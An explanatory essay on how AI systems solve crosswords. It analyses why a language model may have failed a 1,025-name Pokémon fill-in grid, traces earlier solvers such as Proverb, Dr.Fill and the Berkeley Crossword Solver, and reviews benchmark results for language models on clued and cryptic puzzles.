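The 1,025 figure counts each creature once. Digital Trends put the 2025 total at 1,164, including variants such as regional forms and mega evolutions. If the names average 7.3 letters, as the first 150 do, and about half the squares are black, the grid is roughly 114 squares on each side, or about 13,000 squares in total. The smaller grid has fewer than 2,000.

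Sol Pro could have misread such a large picture, got the list of names wrong, faced a much harder search, or needed more time. More than one of these causes may have applied, but each would show up differently in a log of the run.

### Reading a very large picture

Software often shrinks a large image before a model receives it. If the resized image is 1,000 pixels wide, each square of the 150-name grid is about 23 pixels across, and each square of the 1,025-name grid is less than nine. Zooming in recovers the detail only if the model can still open the full-size file.

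Even in a sharp picture, a larger grid has more squares to misread. A model that reads 99.99% of squares correctly has an 83% chance of reading the whole smaller grid correctly, but only a 27% chance with the larger one.

Current models make many mistakes with abstract pictures. On the abstract puzzles in *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 53.1%, compared with 26.8% for 17 other models. Those puzzles test reasoning as well as perception, so the scores don't measure how often models confuse black squares with white ones.

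Yohei Nakajima, the investor and programmer who made the early AI agent BabyAGI, asked whether the model could solve the grid as text. His question suggests that Goodside had sent a picture, and a text version would be a good test. A typed grid would still leave the model 13,000 symbols to count, so a better version would list every slot with its starting square, direction and length. If Sol Pro solved that version in the same time, the picture was probably the problem. A log could also show whether the model had misread the picture if it contained the model's own copy of the grid, which anyone could compare with the original.

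### Getting 1,025 names right

A model that recalls each name correctly 99.9% of the time has an 86% chance of producing a perfect list of 150 names, but only a 36% chance with 1,025. The later games also added awkward spellings. PORYGON2 ends in a digit, FLABÉBÉ has two accents, and TYPE: NULL contains a colon and a space. HO-OH takes four squares or five, depending on whether the grid maker kept the hyphen.

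If errors in the list caused the failure, the list in the log would differ from the official one, and a rerun with the correct list in the prompt should succeed. But a misread picture seems more likely, because a model with web access can look up the names, and Goodside may have supplied them.

### Is the search itself harder?

There are 1025! ways to put 1,025 names into 1,025 slots, or about $10^{2643}$. That is $10^{2380}$ times as many as for 150 names.

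A solver program works from the candidate sets rather than going through these assignments one by one, so the number of assignments is a poor guide to how long it will take. If the lengths follow the same pattern as in the first 150, the candidate sets grow from 4,240 entries in total to about 200,000, a factor of 47. An ordinary laptop can handle either number easily.

The crossings also remain very effective at ruling out wrong names. On the same assumption, the larger list has about 290 seven-letter names instead of 43. A wrong name still matches a known letter by chance one time in 16, so one known letter leaves about 18 wrong candidates, two leave about one, and three leave an average of 0.07. That average is lower than the smaller grid's after two known letters, so one extra known letter per slot more than makes up for a list almost seven times as long.

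The larger grid could still be harder for a program if its maker used few crossings. At the same odds, it needs about 1,500 crossings, or about three per slot, before accidental solutions become unlikely. But 1,024 crossings are enough to connect all the names, and in a grid that sparse, a program discovers its wrong guesses late. MUK is also no longer a certain first answer, because the list now includes another three-letter name, MEW.

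Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, measured puzzle difficulty in a way that would help here. They built 1,000 logic grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and what each person drinks. For each puzzle, they calculated the number of possible arrangements. They also ran Z3, a standard solver program, 32 times and counted conflicts, the points where the program hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. A puzzle with no conflicts can typically be solved by straightforward deduction. Most of the language models they tested struggled once a puzzle had more than about $10^7$ arrangements or 20 conflicts.

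The largest of these puzzles had six houses and six attributes, which gives $(6!)^6$ arrangements, or about $10^{17}$. The 150-name Pokémon grid has about $10^{152}$ arrangements even after sorting the names by length, and Sol Pro reportedly solved it. Running Z3 on both of Goodside's grids would compare their difficulty much better than counting arrangements does. If Z3 found few conflicts in either, a harder search wouldn't explain why a model that was using code failed on the larger grid.

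### Running out of time

Time matters much more for a model that searches in words. At 1,000 tokens per slot, 1,025 names take about a million tokens. That would cost $31 and take 23 minutes on the Cerebras chips OpenAI planned to use, or almost four hours at a tenth of their speed.

A larger grid also leaves more room for mistakes. With four crossings per slot and 99.9% accuracy at each crossing, the chance of making no errors falls from 74% for 150 names to 13% for 1,025. Finding and fixing the errors takes still more time.

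Letting the model run longer would test whether the time limit was the problem. If the log shows a growing set of correct names, the model probably needed more time, but if a program kept failing on a misread grid, a longer run would not have helped.

OpenAI's next-generation model has succeeded at a much longer task. Tyson (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 85-year-old 1941 Enigma-coded message in two days*, reported that the model first wrote its own Enigma simulator and codebreaking software in Python and C++. The message had gone unsolved since someone shared it online in 2005. The run took two days, so it would also have counted as a failure under a one-hour limit.

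### What happens to reasoning models as puzzles grow?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, studied this question with four kinds of puzzle that could be enlarged one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The team collected 25 answers per model for each puzzle and checked every move with a simulator. It allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

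The models' accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to almost zero. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they usually had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct algorithm didn't help in the two puzzles where the team tried it, and they failed at about the same size as before.

Critics objected that some of the answers were too long to write. A 15-disk tower takes at least 32,767 moves, which wouldn't fit in 64,000 tokens even at two tokens a move. Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers with more than 12 disks but kept their conclusion, because the models had already begun to fail at seven or eight. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40.

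Some of the puzzles also had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds three can get at most five pairs across, but the Apple team had also tested six or more. The team responded by using only the results for fewer than six pairs, and pointed out that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

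The objections were right about the largest puzzles, but they don't explain the failures on small ones. Output length shouldn't matter much for the Pokémon grid, since its 13,000 squares fit comfortably in 64,000 tokens. Someone should check that the grid has a solution, because if its maker left out a name or drew a slot too short, no solver could have filled it.

Lin and colleagues found a similar decline with size in their logic puzzles, and they found that reasoning helped a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without long reasoning, solved 36.2% of the puzzles overall but only 1% of the largest group, which had at least $10^{10}$ arrangements. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 71.4% overall and 17% of the largest group. The full o1 solved 81% overall.

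An ordinary solver program helped even more. In *Logic.py* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B, a model without long reasoning, solved 24.9% of the same puzzles by itself and 91.4% when combined with a constraint solver.

Those models are old now, and newer ones can handle larger problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared models on 200 proof problems of different sizes. Gemini 3.1 stayed close to perfect even on the longer problems, and the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 fell only somewhat more. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all fell below 40% on the longest.

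A fill-in may be a harder case. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to fail at smaller sizes on puzzles with many interlocking rules, such as Sudoku. The models could state the rules but had trouble satisfying all of them at once, as a solver must in a crossword with 2,050 crossings.

The most relevant results come from *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026), because it tested GPT-5.6 Sol itself, with and without the ability to run code. The model had to uncover a hidden formula one term at a time. At each step it received all the earlier terms and 32 worked examples, and had to pick the next term from 220 possibilities. It first had to cancel the effect of the earlier terms on each example, so the calculation grew longer with each term.

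| Earlier terms | Sol without code | Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 without code | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors account for four of Sol's six failures with code at 255 terms. Without code, both models did little better at that size than someone picking terms at random.

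Koplow and colleagues also checked whether writing a program helps a model that can't run it. They let two small Qwen models solve one step with code, left the working program in view, and then turned off code execution for the next step. Both models got fewer than 1% of the new answers right, even with three chances to revise, so the gain came from running the program.

A formula isn't a crossword, and Sol Pro may last longer than Sol at high effort, but the experiment makes Goodside's two results easier to reconcile. A model working in words could plausibly manage 150 names and fail well before 1,025, while a model running code should have little trouble with the larger search if it has the right grid and list. Sol Pro probably did write a program. If so, the best guess is that it misread the picture and ran out of time trying to recover.

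### Building a grid is easier than solving one

On 18 July, Goodside showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 laying out all 1,025 names in a crossword on a Klein bottle. This was a different task from the one Sol Pro couldn't do, because Fable could design its own grid instead of having to fill an existing one.

Suppose a constructor starts with PIKACHU and hangs KRABBY from its K. ONIX shares an I with PIKACHU, but if it crosses there, its X lands beside the R of KRABBY and forms a meaningless XR. The constructor can put ONIX aside, run JYNX through the Y of KRABBY, and then use the X of JYNX for ONIX:

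```
P I K A C H U
. . R . . . .
. . A . O . .
. . B . N . .
. . B . I . .
. J Y N X . .
```

When a name doesn't fit, the constructor can move it or make the grid bigger, but a solver can do neither and has to work out which earlier choice was wrong. The constructor can also use any of a vast number of layouts for 1,025 names, while the solver may be looking for the only valid fill. A short program that builds the grid by trying each name in every possible place, and returns later to those it skipped, should rarely get stuck.

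The Klein bottle makes the layout more striking but not necessarily harder to build. It is a closed surface with no edges and no separate inside and outside. When the grid is drawn flat, an across answer that runs off the right side continues at the left side of the same row. A down answer that runs off the bottom continues at the top in the mirror-image column. On a grid 100 squares wide, for example, column 10 continues in column 91.

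Any ordinary crossword with a border of black squares is also a valid Klein bottle crossword, because none of its answers reaches an edge. Answers that wrap around need more care, since the squares on both sides of the join have to agree, but they give the constructor extra places to put a name.

Constructing a crossword is much harder when the pattern of squares is fixed in advance, because the constructor then has to fit a given list into a given grid. This is the same NP-hard problem the solver faces. American newspaper puzzles also normally require every letter to belong to both an across and a down answer, so a loose layout like the one above wouldn't qualify.

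A layout made by Fable would be useful for testing Sol Pro again. If the letters were removed and the slots listed as text, it would be a 1,025-name puzzle that certainly had a solution and didn't require reading a picture.

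## How did earlier programs solve crosswords?

Programs were filling crossword grids without clues decades before GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Most were designed to construct crosswords, not solve them. The program took an empty grid and a dictionary and searched for any legal fill, and a person wrote the clues afterwards. Later programs solved ordinary crosswords by combining this search with ways of guessing answers from clues.

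### Filling a grid from a dictionary

Mazlack's 1976 program had a dictionary of 2,000 three- and four-letter words and ran on an IBM mainframe with 212K of memory, according to *Constructing Crossword Grids* (Meehan and Gray, 1997). The program couldn't fill the grid with whole words, so Mazlack had it work letter by letter instead.

*Search Lessons Learned from Crossword Puzzles* (Ginsberg, Frank and colleagues, 1990) is the closest precedent for the Pokémon search. It describes a program that put whole words into an empty grid, using a dictionary of 24,000 words and a computer with roughly ten megabytes of memory. According to Meehan and Gray, the program filled dense grids as large as 13 by 13 but never finished bigger ones. The hardest 13-by-13 grid had 64 slots and 132 crossings, or about four crossings per slot. A Pokémon grid with 300 crossings would be just as tightly connected,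 with more than twice as many slots.

Ginsberg and colleagues were more interested in search than in crosswords, and mainly found that a program has to look ahead, as the short Pokémon solver earlier does. In Meehan and Gray's example, BOBS fits its own slot but leaves a three-letter slot beginning with PB. A program that doesn't check the crossing slots might fill half the grid before it detects the problem.

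The 1990 program also did better when it chose each slot based on the letters already in the grid than when it followed a fixed order. When it got stuck, going back to a word connected to the problem worked better than going back to the last word placed. The Pokémon solver undoes its latest guess, which is usually enough because its list of names is so short.

Meehan and Gray retried three of the 1990 grids with a faster computer and a dictionary of 105,897 words. They found that the choice of word mattered as well as the choice of slot. If START and QUART both fit, and the first letter also begins a three-letter slot, START is the better choice, because their dictionary had 60 three-letter words starting with S and only two starting with Q. On the 13-by-13 grid, a program that estimated how much choice each word would leave took about six seconds and backtracked 226 times on average. A program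 that took the first ten matching words in the dictionary ran too long or crashed. A 15-by-15 grid with only 30 slots needed fewer than two backtracks, so a grid's size doesn't reliably predict its difficulty.

The Pokémon search is harder than these in one way, because a constructor's program can stop at any legal fill, while the Pokémon solver may have only one to find. It is easier in another, because its lists are much shorter. Meehan and Gray had 14,574 seven-letter words, compared with 43 seven-letter Pokémon. Assuming the same odds of a chance match as before, their program needed four known letters to rule out nearly all the wrong words, while the Pokémon solver needs two. Overall, the 150-name grid is probably the easier search, and today's computers are vastly faster than the one Ginsberg and colleagues used.

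### What clues add

Matthew Ginsberg later wrote a program for solving crosswords, called Dr.Fill. As Ginsberg (2014) explains in *DR.FILL*, an ordinary grid has many legal fills, and only the clues determine which one the constructor had in mind. A clue rarely settles its answer completely, though. "Black Halloween animal" could be BAT or CAT. So these programs give each possible answer a probability, and Dr.Fill looks for the legal grid with the highest overall probability:

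$$\max_{f_1,\ldots,f_n}\ \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f_i \mid c_i)\quad\text{such that the letters agree at every crossing.}$$

Here $c_i$ is the clue for slot $i$, $f_i$ is the answer the program puts there, and $p(f_i \mid c_i)$ is the probability that this answer is right given only that clue. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the clues are independent, which is roughly true unless the puzzle has a theme.

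For example, suppose that "Black Halloween animal" crosses "Place to sleep" at the first letter of both answers. The program gives CAT a probability of 0.7 and BAT 0.3. For the other clue it gives BED 0.8 and COT 0.2. (The numbers are invented.)

| Across | Down | Do the first letters agree? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | BED | No | Not allowed |
| CAT | COT | Yes | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| BAT | BED | Yes | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
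| BAT | COT | No | Not allowed |

The program should choose BAT, even though CAT looked like the better answer to the clue. Given that the letters have to agree, the probability of BAT is 0.24/0.38, or about 63%.

The same formula applies to the Pokémon puzzle. With no clues, every name of the right length gets the same probability and every other string of letters gets zero. All legal fills have the same product, so the formula can't rank them, and the only task left is to search for a legal fill.

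The most probable grid isn't always the best one to hand in. Shazeer, Littman and Keim (1999), in *Solving Crossword Puzzles as Probabilistic Constraint Satisfaction*, give a small puzzle with four legal fills, including these two:

```
I N .        I N .
F U N        T A D
. T O        . G O
```

The fill on the left has a 35% chance of being completely right, the highest of any fill, compared with 27% for the one on the right. But TAD, GO and DO appear in the right-hand fill and in the two fills not shown here, so each of those words has a 65% chance of being right. On average, about 2.4 of the six words in the left-hand grid would be correct, compared with 3.2 in the right-hand grid. FUN had a 70% chance of being right based on its clue, but the crossings cut that to 35%.

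So a solver that wants a perfect puzzle should maximize the product, and a solver that gets credit for each correct word should maximize the expected number of correct words. The second goal is harder to compute exactly because it depends on every legal fill. Shazeer and colleagues estimated it with loopy belief propagation, which uses each slot's probabilities to update the probabilities of the letters in its squares, uses those letters to update the crossing slots, and repeats the process many times. On 70 New York Times puzzles, the share of correct words rose from 51.8% at the start to 89.5% within 25 rounds. The lists of possible answers stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from better use of the grid.

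### Proverb learns from old puzzles

Proverb, the program that used this method, began as a class project at Duke University in the fall of 1998, according to American Scientist's *Going Cruciverbalistic*. Noam Shazeer, who helped write Proverb, later helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

*PROVERB* (Keim, Shazeer and colleagues, 1999) describes a program, Proverb, with 30 modules that suggested answers, each with its own specialty. Given "Farrow of 'Peyton Place'", a movie module ranked MIA first. Another module learned to reword clues, for example by treating "Nice X" as "X in France". Proverb combined the modules' lists, gave more weight to modules that had done well on practice puzzles, and passed the result to the grid-filling program.

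Proverb's most useful resource was a collection of 5,142 old crosswords, about as many as a person would see by doing one a day for 14 years. Crossword constructors often reuse answers and clues, so Keim and colleagues expected 91% of the answers and half of the clues in a new puzzle to be in the collection already. When they removed every module that used the collection, the share of words Proverb got right on their practice puzzles fell from 94.8% to 27.1%.

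On 370 daily puzzles, Proverb got 95.3% of the words right and finished 46.2% of the puzzles without a mistake. It usually took less than 15 minutes per puzzle. Keim and colleagues also ran it on the puzzles from the 1998 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament, the leading American contest for human solvers, where its score would have placed 213th out of 251. Some of those puzzles broke the normal rules, for instance by putting several letters in one square, and Proverb could not produce such answers. Will Shortz, the New York Times crossword editor, was impressed enough to send the team the next year's tournament puzzles in advance and post Proverb's results at the event.

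Proverb received its grids and clues in a form a computer could read, so it never had to work from a picture.

A few years later, another program, WebCrow, used web search engines to look for most of its answers and beat its human challengers at a European AI conference in 2006.

### Dr.Fill searches instead of understanding

Ginsberg designed Dr.Fill to "rely on search to replace understanding". It had more data than Proverb, including 3.8 million clues from over 47,000 puzzles, but it scored answers in a fairly crude way. It checked whether an old clue matched, whether the part of speech was right, whether the clue called for an abbreviation, whether the answer completed a familiar phrase, and whether the word was the sort that constructors like. The right answer only had to rank near the top of the list, because Dr.Fill could then use the crossing words to pick it out.

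Unlike a fill-in, an ordinary crossword has no complete word list. Constructors use phrases, names and odd strings such as MMYY, the answer to a clue about the expiration date on a credit card. Dr.Fill therefore had to allow any string of letters, including all 12 million or so possible strings of five, while giving the meaningless ones very low probabilities. When every answer is a Pokémon, a program can rule out a name for good, but Dr.Fill could never completely rule out a strange string. This made long chains of propagation almost useless, so Dr.Fill looked only one crossing ahead.

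That one crossing still helped a lot. Before entering a word, Dr.Fill estimated how much worse it would make the best remaining answers in the crossing slots. In New York Times puzzles, it entered an average of 59.4 correct words before its first mistake. When Ginsberg had it judge each word only by its own clue, the average fell to 25.3. Dr.Fill also started with the slots where the best answer was furthest ahead of the second best and, much as people do, left the puzzling clues until the crossings had supplied some letters.

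Ordinary backtracking would have been a poor way to recover from that first mistake because it changes the latest guesses first. A program that makes a mistake at the sixtieth word can spend all its time rearranging the words that come after. Dr.Fill instead used a version of limited discrepancy search. On the first pass, it took its top-ranked choice at every step. On the second pass, it could reject one of those choices at any point in the search, on the third it could reject two, and so on. With $k$ slots and at most $n$ rejections, the search takes no more than $(k+1)^{n+1}$ steps. For a 78-word puzzle and two rejections, the limit is about 493,000 steps, which a computer can run quickly.

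Each time Dr.Fill completed a grid, it removed one word at a time to see whether a better one would fit. Ginsberg tested this on the seven puzzles from the 2010 tournament. With the basic search alone, Dr.Fill would have tied for 89th place, and with the extra check it would have tied for 43rd. It rose to 38th when it also solved parts of the grid independently once filled words had separated them. This final version got 27 of the 643 words wrong and took 11 minutes in total. Dan Feyer, the human champion, took 35 minutes and made no mistakes.

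### From 141st to the top score

Ginsberg had run that test on puzzles from a past tournament. In its first appearance at a current one, in 2012, Dr.Fill did much worse. Wallace, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Crossword Solving*, list its results over the following years:

| Year | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 10,060 | 141st |
| 2013 | 10,550 | 92nd |
| 2014 | 10,790 | 67th |
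| 2015 | 10,920 | 55th |
| 2016 | 11,205 | 41st |
| 2017 | 11,795 | 11th |
| 2018 | 10,740 | 78th |
| 2019 | 11,795 | 14th |
| 2021, with the Berkeley group | 12,825 | 1st |

The organizers canceled the 2020 tournament because of the pandemic. Wallace and colleagues attribute the general improvement to changes in the program and more data. The improvement was uneven, perhaps because the tournament has only seven scored puzzles, so one or two with a strange gimmick can lower a program's rank by dozens of places.

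The big change in 2021 was in how the program answered clues. Wallace and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a pair of neural networks on 6.4 million clues and their answers. One network turned a clue into a list of numbers, and the other did the same for each of about 438,000 known answers. The program then ranked the answers by how well their numbers matched the clue's. On New York Times clues, the right answer was among the top 1,000 suggestions 94.6% of the time, compared with 84.4% for Dr.Fill's older method. If the right answer was anywhere among those suggestions, the grid-filling stage almost always found it.

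For the tournament, the team combined these networks with Dr.Fill's search. Their program scored 12,825 points, and the best of the 1,033 human competitors scored 12,810. Solvers get 10 points for each correct word, 150 for a perfect puzzle, and 25 for each full minute left on the clock, but wrong letters reduce the time bonus. The 15-point margin was smaller than the bonus for a single minute. According to PuzzCulture's *Darmok* (2026), the program solved most of the puzzles in under a minute and made three mistakes. It won under the tournament's rules, but the win owed a good deal to speed, and the top prize still went to a person.

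Wallace and colleagues then replaced Dr.Fill's search as well, and called the result the Berkeley Crossword Solver. It used loopy belief propagation, as Proverb had, to produce a first draft of the grid. It then tried changing one or two doubtful letters at a time and used another language model to judge whether the new answers suited their clues. In one puzzle this turned PURAAGANCE into PURECHANCE over two rounds, but the solver still ended with NAUCI where the answer was FAUCI. Its training data stopped in 2019, before Anthony Fauci became widely known.

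The final stage raised the share of 2021 New York Times puzzles in which the solver got every word right from 44.3% to 81.7%, compared with 70.5% for Dr.Fill. On the 2021 tournament puzzles, the solver would have scored 13,065, with one wrong letter in the whole set.

Of the 43 Times puzzles it failed to solve perfectly, 21 had unusual themes, such as four letters sharing a square. Such themes were also hard for Proverb and Dr.Fill, because they change the rules and the solver has to work out how. The Pokémon theme doesn't change the rules, so it doesn't pose this problem.

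### Darmok and the cryptic crossword

The standard crossword in British newspapers is the cryptic, in which a clue combines a definition with wordplay such as an anagram or a hidden word. The grid also gives less help than in an American puzzle, because typically only about half the letters of an answer are shared with crossing answers, rather than all of them. Early programs did badly with the wordplay. Deits's 2015 rule-based solver, which used a hand-written grammar to try every possible structure for a clue, solved 7.3% of clues.

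Siddhartha Chatterjee's program Darmok has done far better. (He may be the Siddhartha Chatterjee whom Keim and colleagues thanked in 1999 for help with Proverb.) PuzzCulture reports that at the 2025 Times Crossword Championship, Darmok solved two of the three semifinal puzzles in seven minutes but gave up on the last one with one clue unsolved. Mark Goodliffe won the tournament for the fourteenth time, and a post on Times for the Times, a site for people who solve the London newspaper's crosswords, cheerfully noted that he had beaten the AI solver.

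In 2026 Darmok outperformed all the human competitors. The deciding clue in the final was "Wolf trap missing its lowest crosspiece?", which had a five-letter answer. The crossing answers gave S, A and F as the first, third and fifth letters, which left SCARF and SNARF. Both can mean "wolf", in the sense of eating greedily. A trap is a SNARE, and removing the bottom stroke of the E turns it into an F, so the answer is SNARF. Goodliffe and two other finalists got it wrong. Liam Hughes, 29, got it right and won the title after finishing in ten minutes. Darmok also got it right and finished faster than Hughes.

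ONIX and JYNX can tie in the same way in the Pokémon grid, but there the solver has no clue to go back to.

Chatterjee doesn't seem to have published a technical account of Darmok. It could combine a general-purpose language model with a separate grid-filling program, or it could use models trained specially for cryptic clues. It's also unclear how much Chatterjee changed between the two championships. One unsolved clue decided the 2025 result and one tricky answer decided the 2026 final, so Darmok may have improved less in that year than the results suggest. Still, it must be very good at wordplay to finish puzzles like these faster than the best human solvers.

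## How well do language models solve crosswords with clues?

In 2023, the best language model hardly ever finished a puzzle with ten clues. By the end of 2026, the best models could solve a championship crossword from a single prompt.

Proverb and Dr.Fill had separate parts for answering clues and for fitting the answers together. A language model on its own has to do both as it writes. Even early models could answer many clues, because their training text covered many of the subjects of crossword clues. They had more trouble with letters and with undoing wrong answers.

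### Letters and early mistakes

A language model receives words as tokens, not letters. It gets each token as a list of numbers that doesn't show the spelling, so it has to learn the token's letters and length from its training text. Saha and colleagues suspect that web pages listing words by length help somewhat.

To test this, they asked eight models to count the letters in familiar words and in random strings of the same lengths. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right for 86.0% of the words and 62.1% of the random strings. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 87.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo's barely fell, from 99.8% to 98.8%. A general method of counting should work about equally well on both, so the weaker models were probably relying partly on memorized lengths.

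For language models, producing an answer of the right length is harder than counting the letters in one. When GPT-4 Turbo was given the clue and the number of letters, 16.9% of its answers to New York Times clues and 26.2% of its answers to cryptic clues were the wrong length. Many of these were close in meaning to the right answer, such as LECTURER for PROFESSOR or NANNA for GRANNY. Of all GPT-4 Turbo's wrong answers that were close in meaning to the right one, 46.4% were the wrong length.

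A wrong answer does more harm in a crossword than in a quiz, because its letters mislead the solver about the answers that cross it. A model that prints its answers straight away can't erase a mistake as a person can.

### Giving GPT-4 a way to go back

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on twenty 5-by-5 crosswords, each with five across clues and five down clues. In the simplest test, the prompt included five solved examples, and GPT-4 then wrote out the grid. In another, it listed the ten words before writing the grid.

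Yao and colleagues' own method used an ordinary search program to direct GPT-4. The program turned the letters already in the grid into patterns for the remaining slots. It then prompted GPT-4 five times for words that might go in next, with a confidence level for each, and entered the most promising one. GPT-4 then assessed whether each remaining clue still had a possible answer. For example, with TASKS in the top row and MOTOR below it, the answer to the down clue "To heap" would have to start with TM. When GPT-4 rated a clue impossible, the program removed the last word and tried another.

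| Method | Letters right | Words right | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the grid straight away | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| List the words, then write the grid | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Search with backtracking | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Search without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

GPT-4 had the same vocabulary in all four tests, so not knowing the words can't be the main reason it scored low with plain prompting. Listing the words first hardly helped, and most of the gain from the search disappeared when the program couldn't backtrack.

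This is the same procedure as the Pokémon solver's, with GPT-4's judgment in place of a word list. GPT-4 was sometimes wrong. For example, it took AGEND, an obsolete form of AGENDUM, for a misspelling of AGENDA, and an error like that could make the program abandon a correct grid. The search completed 7 of the 20 puzzles but submitted only 4 of them. With only 20 puzzles, each one changes the success rate by five percentage points, so the exact rates don't mean much.

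In 2024, Saha and colleagues used a similar approach on full-size puzzles. Their program had a model answer every clue, kept the largest connected group of answers that agreed at their crossings, and threw out the rest. Then it had the model try the empty slots again, given the letters from the answers it had kept. It repeated this until the grid was full or it reached a limit on attempts or cost.

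On 100 Monday crosswords from the New York Times, GPT-4 Turbo answered 43.5% of the clues correctly by itself. With the search, it answered 89.6% of the clues correctly, got 93.1% of the letters right, and solved 48 of the puzzles perfectly. Llama 3 70B improved from 22.3% of the clues to 59.4% with the search, but didn't finish a single puzzle.

Monday puzzles are the easiest of the week, and specialized solvers such as Berkeley's still did much better. But those solvers had learned from millions of old clues, while GPT-4 Turbo had no special training for crosswords. Its knowledge of language was already good enough for an easy puzzle if another program managed the grid.

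### Mollick's test of o1-preview

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, could try out and reject answers in its chain of reasoning. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, had early access and wrote on his blog, One Useful Thing, about testing it with a crossword. He typed out eight clues from the upper left corner of a very hard puzzle, because o1-preview couldn't see images.

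Mollick also gave the clues to Anthropic's Claude, which at the time answered without a long chain of reasoning. It guessed STAR for 1 down, tried to fit the rest of the corner to that wrong answer, and made no progress.

The reasoning model considered many possible answers over 108 seconds, but it also got 1 down, "Galaxy cluster", wrong. It chose COMA, a real cluster of galaxies, and then filled other slots with words such as OUCH and MUSICIANS, which were wrong and didn't all fit. The right answer was APPS, because Galaxy is also a line of Samsung phones. Mollick admitted that the clue had stumped him too.

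He then told o1-preview that 1 down was APPS. After about another minute, it solved the rest correctly, but it also answered a 23 across that wasn't among the clues he had given it.

The 2024 puzzle had ordinary clues, and the model finished it only after Mollick supplied one of the eight answers. In July 2026 he compared that test with the Pokémon grid. The comparison is fair as a measure of how many interlocking answers a model can keep track of. That number rose from seven, with a hint, to 150 in less than two years.

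But o1-preview had failed because it misread a clue, and the Pokémon grid has no clues. Trying and rejecting answers only helps if the model thinks of the right one, and o1-preview never considered that the clue might refer to phones rather than galaxies. Sol Pro's success with the Pokémon names doesn't show that it would have thought of APPS. Also, o1-preview couldn't run code, while Sol Pro may have solved its grid with a program.

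Giving Sol Pro the same eight clues would be a more direct comparison. However, Mollick's post has been on the web since 2024 and includes the answer to 1 down, so the model may have seen it in training.

### Text and pictures

Yao, Saha and Mollick all gave their models text, but Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CrossWordBench*, tested more than 20 models on crosswords in both text and pictures. They generated their own grids, so the models couldn't have memorized the finished puzzles. Their main English set had 100 puzzles on 7-by-7 grids, with about 12 words each, and 100 on 14-by-14 grids, with about 35 each. The text version showed the grid as a table of zeros and ones for the white and black squares, followed by the clues. The picture version had the grid and clues in a single image.

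The team counted how many words a model got right and how often its across and down answers had the same letter where they crossed, whether or not that letter was correct.

| Model and input | Words right, 7-by-7 | Crossings that agree, 7-by-7 | Words right, 14-by-14 | Crossings that agree, 14-by-14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini at high effort, text | 58.7% | 89.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, text | 64.6% | 67.8% | 47.2% | 35.6% |
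| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, text | 48.2% | 47.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picture | 47.9% | 36.6% | 41.6% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o, text | 41.0% | 28.8% | 33.8% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o, picture | 34.8% | 23.4% | 35.0% | 19.0% |

The top two rows show reasoning models, and the others show models answering without long reasoning. GPT-4o got two-fifths of the words right in the small puzzles, but its answers agreed at fewer than a third of the crossings. It was mostly answering each clue separately. The reasoning models made much better use of the grid and, unlike the other models, did better on words with more crossings.

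In the small grids, o3-mini's answers agreed at 89% of the crossings, but only 59% of its words were right. Wrong words can agree at every crossing in a clued crossword. This can't happen in a Pokémon fill-in if the grid has a unique solution and each name is used once.

Models misread pictures of crosswords even when Leng and colleagues gave them completed grids and asked them only to read out the words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read 95.4% of the across words correctly but only 76.0% of the down words. For GPT-4o, the figures were 88.6% and 44.8%. Models that read grids less accurately also tended to solve crosswords less accurately, with a correlation of 0.94.

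Longer reasoning didn't help Claude with puzzles given as images. With thinking mode on, it read fewer of the down words correctly (65.4%) and solved fewer words in the small puzzles (36.5%). The same mode improved its results on puzzles given as text.

This gives some support to the idea that Sol Pro misread Goodside's picture of the 1,025-name grid, but these models date from early 2025 or before and couldn't zoom in on part of an image as they reasoned. Nobody seems to have published scores for current models on the same puzzles. The newest crossword results are for cryptic crosswords.

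### Cryptic clues

In a cryptic clue, the definition is at one end and the rest is wordplay that builds the answer's letters. In a November 2026 paper on Darmok, Siddhartha Chatterjee gives this example for a down slot: "Note invested in aluminium raised capital (4)". The definition is "capital". MI, a note in the do-re-mi scale, goes inside AL, the chemical symbol for aluminium, to make AMIL. "Raised" means those letters are read upward, which gives LIMA, the capital of Peru.

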